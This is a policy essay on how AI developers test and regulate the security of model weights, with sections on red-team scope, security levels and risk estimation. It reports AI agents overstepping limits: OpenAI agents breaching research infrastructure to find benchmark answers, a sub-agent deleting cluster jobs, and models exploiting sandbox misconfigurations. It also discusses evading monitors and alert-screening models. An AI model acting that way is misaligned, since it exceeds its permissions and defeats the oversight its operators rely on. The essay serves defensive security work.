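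A developer can reasonably hide the weak points of a control, but the February report gives test results for another sensitive defence, a Claude model that reviews what AI coding agents do inside Anthropic. The reviewer caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, all 37 in a set from AISI, 98% of 46 supplied by other outside researchers, and all five real sessions edited to include an attack. Five cases are weak evidence, since a reviewer that caught only 55% of such attacks would still catch five in a row about one time in 20. Readers can work that out because Anthropic published the numbers. For the security of its model weights, Anthropic could similarly publish how long each red team exercise lasted and what AI the testers had, without describing any weakness.

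According to rud.is, a staff member at METR, an outside organisation, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. High scores on prepared cases evidently don't guarantee that a defence will stop a determined person. This test was about whether AI agents could escape notice, though, and a thief from outside would face different obstacles.

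According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power since April 2026 to request an outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report.

Public information about how OpenAI tests its own security comes mostly from other organisations. An OpenAI job advertisement, copied by the recruitment site Jobverse, is for an engineer to carry out penetration tests and "open-scope red and purple team operations". In April, SpecterOps (2026) said it had worked with red teams and defenders at organisations including OpenAI. SpecterOps also has access to OpenAI's less restricted cyber models, but its announcement doesn't mention using them on OpenAI itself.

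After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said its models now search its own systems for software flaws, configuration mistakes, excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. AI also screens nearly all initial security alerts before a person sees them. A red team can now also measure whether an attacker can make an alert look harmless to the screening model, in which case an analyst may never see it.

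The companies' accounts compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks its systems | Outside testers and red teams, bounty hunters; a METR staff member for the monitoring | Its own engineers, according to the job advertisement |
| How often | "Regularly" | No schedule in these accounts |
| Attackers it has in mind | Criminals, corporate spies, basic insiders | "Realistic attack scenarios", in the advertisement |
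| Use of AI | Pre-release models try to break out of its isolated environments | Models search for attack paths |
| Published results | Detailed for monitoring, none for attacks on the weights | A detailed account of the Hugging Face incident, which was not a commissioned test |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers other developers including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, finds that 11 company policies address the security of model weights. This count doesn't show how the companies test their protections. Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, gives only general advice about AI agents and doesn't describe how Google tests the servers that hold its models.

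In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) speaks for an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told a US congressional subcommittee that the novelty of advanced AI "does not demand novel security practices". He named penetration testing and red teaming among the basic practices and said companies should keep adapting them. His position allows for testing with stronger tools, such as AI agents, but the published accounts don't establish whether the members' outside testers have such tools.

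### Which attackers the tests have to imitate

Anthropic says ASL-3 should stop thieves including criminal gangs, corporate spies, basic insiders and state programmes that attack many organisations indiscriminately. The standard excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, insiders who can access systems that process the weights, and about ten non-state groups able to build new attack chains from zero-days. This is close to OC3 on RAND's scale, though RAND's OC3 includes an insider with real access, whom Anthropic might exclude. The August report left states with novel zero-day attacks out of scope, and Anthropic said no leading developer could yet withstand them.

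Anthropic's standard defines some attackers by who they are and others by what they can do. It covers criminal gangs, but not gangs that can chain zero-days together. This division works only while very few gangs have that skill. Google found a criminal with a zero-day exploit that AI had helped to develop, which suggests that the number could grow, although one exploit is far less than a full chain. A red team that played a criminal gang in 2025 had little reason to hunt for zero-days. By late 2026 it should at least try, using the kind of model a gang could run. If it succeeds, Anthropic would have to decide whether the standard still covers that gang.

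Anthropic expects the problem to grow. According to rud.is, the reasons in the August report include that the company keeps adding computing sites of uneven security, that models improve faster than defences, and that blocking other ways of copying a model makes stealing the weights more attractive.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in an outside platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took the weights, but a red team confined to Anthropic's own network would not have found the flaw, so the scope of a test should include such platforms wherever their owners consent.

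In the other incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover those agents, so staff noticed only the damage. A test of Anthropic's ability to detect intruders should therefore include a route through an unmonitored agent, since a capable intruder would look for one.

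### What laws and codes require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test the models adversarially and to protect them and their physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack. The required testing covers the model's behaviour, which is the kind of red teaming that GPT-Red illustrates. The Act also requires developers to protect their networks but does not prescribe a particular test. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, also has them name the kinds of attacker their security should withstand.

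| Rule | Force | What it asks about security |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding, the code voluntary | Adequate protection; signatories of the code name the attackers they defend against |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Large developers publish a similar framework |
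| Illinois's law | Audits from 2028 | Audits of developers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary and unenforceable | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

None of the five appears to require testers to have AI as strong as the attackers'. A company that names criminal gangs as likely attackers under the EU code has good reason to give its testers the tools a gang would use, but it has to reach that conclusion itself. In METR's (2025) model framework, which is based mainly on the code, a fictional developer encrypts its unreleased weights and limits unmonitored internal access to them.

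California's law mainly requires disclosure, so a developer with weak tests could comply by describing its practices truthfully. Anthropic says its framework under that law covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. When it backed the bill in 2025, Anthropic also argued that developers should have to give more detail about their tests than the bill required. That would be a useful change, particularly if the detail included which AI models the testers used.

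The laws resemble company practice partly because lawmakers started from it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Where those frameworks were vague about testing, they gave lawmakers little to use.

An auditor who checks only whether a company kept its promises would pass a company that promised very little. Auditors could also read the red team's report and check which AI the testers had. The White House accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) could ask their auditors to do this without waiting for a new law.

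### Lending testers the developer's own model

A developer can give its testers a model that hardly any attacker has. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos and doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI had a similar head start last summer. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level, and customers began to receive Astra about four weeks later.

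Anthropic and OpenAI both report using AI to test their own systems. In August Anthropic said that it has pre-release models try to break out of its virtualisation software, which keeps programs on the same physical machine apart. It has also used its models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. It gives no results for either. In a separate review of records from recent evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems, though models had exploited various configuration mistakes. Help Net Security's account doesn't name the models that search OpenAI's systems.

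Neither company appears to have reported lending an unreleased model to an outside red team to attack the servers that hold its weights. Escaping from a sandbox is one part of such an attack. An outside thief would first have to get in, then reach the weights and copy terabytes of data without anyone stopping the transfer.

A fuller test might find faults like those in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents got through its research infrastructure by combining several weaknesses, some of them previously unknown. The agents were already inside and were looking for benchmark answers, so the incident doesn't show that they could have stolen weights. But it does show that OpenAI's earlier checks had left faults in place.

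An attack route that only an unreleased model can find is less urgent than one a criminal could use today. Suppose testers with such a model find six routes to a dummy file on a copy of the weight servers. They run the best open-weight model on the same copy ten times, and it finds two of the six. The company should close those two first. How much longer it has to close the other four depends on how quickly attackers catch up. If the model was ready in August and went on sale in September, and open-weight models trail new releases by four to seven months, criminals could be running an equivalent by some point between January and April. The company would have five to eight months from August to finish the repairs.

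AI developers can schedule security tests around their model releases. Their security staff get each new model before anyone else, so they can test with it before release and treat the release date as the deadline for fixing the worst faults. Developers that test on an annual schedule lose this advantage.

Testers who are lent such a model still need to be skilled, because it would be least useful to those who don't know which of its leads matter. SpecterOps argues that a large organisation may have billions of possible attack paths, too many for people to analyse alone, and that people and AI have different strengths.

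### The risks of lending it

Any use of a developer's own model can bring leaks and blind spots. Lending testers an unreleased model to attack the developer's weights adds another risk, because the model would be searching for a way to reach its own files. Anthropic already lists models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the dangers it must guard against, and a successful test would produce working instructions for doing so. Staff should keep the test records out of future training data, because a later model could learn the company's weak points from them.

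Anthropic advises outside evaluators to have a model study a sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it gets out. A developer could test its weight servers more safely by following the same steps on a copy that holds a dummy file, then letting human testers try any successful route on the real servers. The copy would not show how hard it is to get in from outside, so the developer would have to test that separately.

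The developer could also keep the model on its own machines and have outside testers direct it there. That lowers the chance of a leak but makes it harder to hide the exercise from the defenders.

A company may also hesitate to run its strongest model at all. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses the growing risks of developing and testing such models internally. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure, and held back certain larger runs until late August. At such a moment, the company would benefit most from a strong attack on its own defences, but has the least reason to trust them to contain the attacker. The best solution is to start with an isolated copy of its systems, because this doesn't require the live defences to work.

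### Testing the highest level

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs a project to make RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) achievable. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the institute, describes over 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and government. They plan to produce a draft standard, a roadmap and working prototypes. They want American AI developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

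The task force says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that companies will probably not reach it before AI automates much of AI research. Its public description covers mapping threats, finding gaps and building prototypes, but not how anyone would test a finished system. This is a problem, if only because a company that began a red team exercise after activating SL5 could be using the system for months before the results came in. To avoid that, testers would have to attack the prototypes beforehand and limit the live exercise to what had changed.

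Anthropic reported in October that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, including work towards isolated networks. In May it had doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic used the prototypes mostly to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and it didn't build matching physical protections. A red team could therefore use them to test whether an agent can escape through the software, but not whether an intruder could enter the building.

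Nobody can hire a red team as capable as an OC5 attacker, but the developer's strongest unreleased model, with safeguards off, is probably the best available substitute for some of that attacker's technical lead. The model can't recruit a spy or use access that a state has built up over decades, so experienced people would have to simulate both.

The testers could also concentrate on components that the layers of defence share. If each of SL5's eight layers had a 10% chance of failing against a given attacker, and the failures were independent, all eight would fail together once in 100 million attempts. But if five of them relied on the same operating system, one zero-day could defeat all five, and the remaining three would fail together once in 1,000 attempts. AI models are already good at searching widely used software for such flaws, and a developer could begin this work before the rest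 of the SL5 facility exists.

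## Turning test results into required protection levels

RAND built its security levels from specialists' estimates of which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out in 2024. A test with current AI can show that one of those estimates is now wrong. Whether a company then needs more protection depends on which of three methods is used to turn the result into a requirement.

### Three ways to change the requirement

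A standard-setter can revise its estimate of what each attacker tier can do. RAND's specialists scored the feasibility of attacks from one to five, and RAND put each defence at the lowest level where they judged the matching attack feasible. Suppose they scored one method of moving between servers 2 for OC3, a criminal group of about ten professionals, and 4 for OC4, a typical state operation. The defence against it would then first appear at SL4. If tests show that ten people with an AI agent can now use the method routinely, the OC3 score rises to 4 and the defence belongs in SL3. SL3 would still mean withstanding criminal groups, but every company at that level would have more to do. Such a change needs evidence from many networks, because a method that works in one company may fail in the next.

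A company can also move one asset to a higher level. A good reason to do so is that the asset has become more valuable or attracts stronger attackers. A failed test is often a poor reason. If testers acting as a gang reach weights that the company thought it held at SL3, the company never achieved SL3, and it should repair what failed before it pays for SL4.

In August 2026, early tests of GPT-6 Astra couldn't rule out that its cyber capability was Critical under OpenAI's safety rules, so OpenAI scaled up its security controls and the testing of its safeguards. A model is Critical if it can, by itself, discover zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. The tests showed that a thief would gain more by stealing the model, though they didn't measure OpenAI's defences.

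The remaining option is to define a level by an outcome. For example, SL3 could require that five experienced testers, given an employee's account and the best open-weight model available that month, fail to copy a marked file from the weight servers in 12 weeks. The testers' tools would then improve without anyone rewriting the standard.

However, passing once proves little. If an agent fails in all 12 attempts on a copy of the network, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. It takes 29 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on AISI's Zero Energy range, 29 runs would cost about $4,900, though failed runs might cost more. Running 29 twelve-week exercises with people would be unaffordable. A required outcome also doesn't specify how engineers should achieve it, so it works better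 as a check on RAND's lists of measures than as a replacement for them.

### Can amateurs now breach hardened networks?

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a simulated company network without a planted route, cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. RAND defines an OC1 attacker, typically a hobbyist, as having up to $1,000 and several days. That is enough for five consecutive median runs, which would take a little over three days. Two runs of GPT-6 Astra, the slower of the two models that succeeded, would also fit. One might conclude that amateurs can now breach hardened networks, since SL1 is supposed to stop amateurs and Zero Energy had protections that SL1 doesn't require.

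That conclusion is wrong, because RAND also defines its attackers by their skill, infrastructure and access.

A hobbyist couldn't have bought the same run, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were random, someone who tried eight phrasings of a request would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. But an attack on a whole network needs many answers, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

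RAND's amateur attacker starts with no access, whereas the models started inside the network because of a router fault. Mathur reports AISI's point that a real attacker would still have to get in, and then avoid or outpace any security team. Getting in can be easy. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports an NCSC finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. An AI developer should be better than most at closing these routes, so the missing step of getting in would matter more there.

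No defenders were monitoring Zero Energy. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A hobbyist would also be less able than a professional to notice that an agent was about to be detected.

The Zero Energy range fell short of SL1 in one respect. RAND expects even SL1 companies to install updates within about two weeks, but the range's software updates dated from before September, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A company that installed updates on SL1's schedule would have had at least eight more weeks of fixes.

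**The goal.** The models stopped at an administrator's password, and a thief would still have to get the weights out.

A run costs $168 on a network that the model always beats. If the same model could beat only one real network in 20, an attacker would spend about $3,400 per break-in, which is beyond an OC1 budget but well within OC2's $10,000. Open-weight models could lower that cost. At the rates AISI paid for them earlier in 2026, the median run's 73.1 million tokens would cost about $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $34 with GLM-5.2, though an open-weight model good enough to do the job might cost more to run.

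These conditions won't all last equally long. In the following invented example, each figure is the chance of completing a step after completing the ones above it:

| Step | Amateur today | Amateur with an open-weight equivalent | Criminal group with an open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a model that will do the work | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Gets into the network | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| The model finds a route to administrator control | 80% | 80% | 80% |
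| Nobody stops the attack in time | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| All four | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |

An open-weight equivalent makes the amateur ten times as likely to succeed, but the amateur still usually fails. The criminal group's chance of success rises more in absolute terms because it can already do the other steps. If these figures are roughly right, standard-setters should first revise their assumptions about OC2 and OC3.

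Even with these caveats, an attacker who has such a model and is already inside may no longer need a skilled team to find a way through a carefully designed network. Zorz reports that Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. An SL3 company that counts its internal network controls as one of two independent layers should therefore check that they hold against an agent.

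The result doesn't show which tier would have beaten Zero Energy without AI, because no one has published how long people would need. AISI could measure that time by giving the range to a human team with an OC3 budget.

### Turning results into estimates of risk

Knowing that an attack is feasible doesn't tell a company how often to expect it or how much to spend on preventing it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe a method for estimating this. It calculates the expected yearly loss from one kind of attack as

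number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They built nine risk models of this form, from phishing by OC1 attackers to espionage by OC5 attackers. Within each of two pairs, the models differ in the size of the victim, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended targets. To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that the attack succeeds only if every step does.

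Each model starts with a baseline for attackers who get no real help from AI, based mostly on data from before attackers widely used AI. The next step is to estimate how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks come from the Cybench benchmark and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes. On Cybench, difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve the task.

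For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates at a larger scale. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI at the time increased the estimated risk through more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage. AI didn't consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, which is a reason not to move every tier up by the same amount. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

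The method also needs benchmarks that the best models haven't yet mastered, because once a model solves every task, the benchmark can't show how much further its abilities go. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that leading models were outpacing hacking benchmarks. Red team results could help because they measure success against the company's own defences.

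Suppose experts think a gang has a 30% chance of getting into an AI developer's network, a 20% chance of then reaching the weight servers, and a 50% chance of getting the files out. An attempt would succeed 3% of the time. With two attempts a year, the developer should expect about one theft every 17 years. The developer's testers then run an agent on a copy of the internal network, and it reaches the weight servers in nine of ten runs.

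The company can combine the experts' 20% estimate with the agent's 90% success rate on the copy, since it would rely too much on the copy if it used the 90% alone. If the experts give their estimate the same weight as ten earlier attempts with two successes, the combined result is 11 successes in 20, or 55%. The chance of a theft per attempt then rises to about 8%, and the company should expect one theft every six years. If the agent had failed all ten times, the estimate would have fallen to 10%, not to zero.

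How much weight to give the experts' figure is a matter of judgement. The test also covers only the middle step, so the chances for the other steps and the number of attackers still have to come from other tests and from intelligence. The damage is the hardest part to estimate, because the nine risk models measure losses in dollars and none covers the theft of model weights.

### How long a result lasts

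In December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to review it. According to Zorz, Haigh reasons that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months, so models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's will probably be openly available during 2027. Counting from the release dates, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and March 2027, and one of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May. AISI's summer estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag would extend the end of each range by a month.

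Haigh also advised organisations to fix flaws within hours and to replace or take offline any internet-facing system they can't scan, update or monitor. Until they do, they should assume someone may already have broken into it. A company setting protection levels therefore can't count such a system as a working layer of defence.

The 2025 cut-off is a sensible minimum for organisations that seldom review their risks, but it is too lenient for an AI developer. A risk analysis from March 2026 would meet it, although by then no model had completed even The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended range. A better rule would depend on the tools available to testers and attackers.

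A finding remains valid until somebody repairs the flaw. The reassurance from a clean report lasts only until the relevant attackers have better tools than the testers had. For criminals who rely on open-weight models, the time left is roughly

the open-weight lag − the age of the testers' model when the report arrives

If testers get a leading model on the day of its release, attack for 12 weeks, and take another four to write their report, the model is almost four months old when they finish. If open-weight models trail leading ones by four to seven months, attackers will be able to download an equally strong model between about ten days and three months after a clean report. If the testers had used the best open-weight model, attackers would already have access to it, and a better one could be released at any time. A state service may already have a model as strong as the testers', so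 a company should assume it has no head start there.

The report's value then falls gradually. In the earlier example, a company with a 60% chance of having a usable route still had a 23% chance after a clean report from testers who would find 80% of such routes. If attackers' tools improve until the same test would have found only half of the routes they can use, that chance rises to 43%, even if nothing in the company has changed. It would rise further if the better tools also opened new routes.

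Nobody can predict the date of the next large improvement. In April the British government told business leaders that the abilities of leading models were doubling every four months instead of every eight, according to Wired-Gov. That would mean eightfold growth in a year, compared with less than threefold at the slower rate. Specialists can also misjudge the pace, as AISI did when it expected Zero Energy to hold through 2026.

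A company with a copy of its important systems could therefore run a current agent against it every three months. That allows for the shortest lag, four months, less one month for repairs. A full exercise with people could remain annual, unless one of these events calls for an earlier test:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches the one the testers used | The agent's attack on the copy, with the new model |
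| A restricted model becomes public, or someone steals it | The same attack with that model, and the risk estimate |
| Investigators catch a likely attacker using a new method | That method, on the live network |
| The company adds a data centre, a supplier or an AI agent with sensitive access | The new part and its connections |
| The company starts to train a much stronger model | The choice of security level, before training ends |

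The intervals and events are inferences from the lag and from past cases, not a published standard.

### The case against automatic tightening

There are good arguments against a rule that raises a company's required protection level whenever a test goes badly, though it would be simple to enforce.

Defenders also benefit from AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Suppose attackers' AI raises their chance of success from 10% to 20%, but defenders' AI stops half of the attacks that would have worked. The chance of success is back at 10%, but a rule based on tests without defenders would still require more protection. Requirements should therefore depend mainly on tests in which the company's real defences are running.

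These benefits won't reach everyone equally. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC expected some systems to keep pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large proportion to fall behind. Companies that build the models should find it easier than most to keep pace.

Network tests may also lead developers to spend money in the wrong place. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insider threats and operations against physical equipment. If that is right, a developer that adds network controls every time an AI agent succeeds in a test could neglect the risk of a planted employee.

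High security is also expensive. Moving from SL3 to SL4 doubles the number of independent layers of defence, even if the test found only one badly configured server. Suppose the move costs $300 million a year in equipment and lost research time, and a theft would cost the company $10 billion. The move pays off only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least three percentage points. If the theft would cost society as a whole $100 billion, a reduction of 0.3 points is enough. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on a test result but want different security levels.

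Single tests are also noisy. AISI and Irregular reached apparently conflicting results about GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets, so a rule based on one evaluation could require the opposite of a rule based on the other. If each test had a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a break-in, a company that ran four a year would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Noise is less of a problem when testers have shown a complete route into the company, because someone else can check it by following the same steps. The company should fix a confirmed route in any case, but before anyone raises the required protection level, a second team could test whether the problem extends beyond that route.

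The most serious problem is that developers could choose weak testers. In the earlier example, 60% of companies had a usable route. Strong testers would find it at 48% of all companies and weak testers at 18%. If each finding led to an expensive new requirement, a developer could cut its chance of facing one by more than half by hiring weak testers. Narrowing the test's scope or refusing to pay for a good model could have a similar effect.

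One way to remove this incentive is to let a company's claim to a level expire when its last test goes out of date, even if no one has found a flaw. Only a test with tools at least as good as the relevant attackers' would renew the claim, so the company would gain nothing by hiring weak testers. For the rule to work, someone outside the company would have to judge the testers and their tools, as financial authorities can when they object to a bank's choice of red team.
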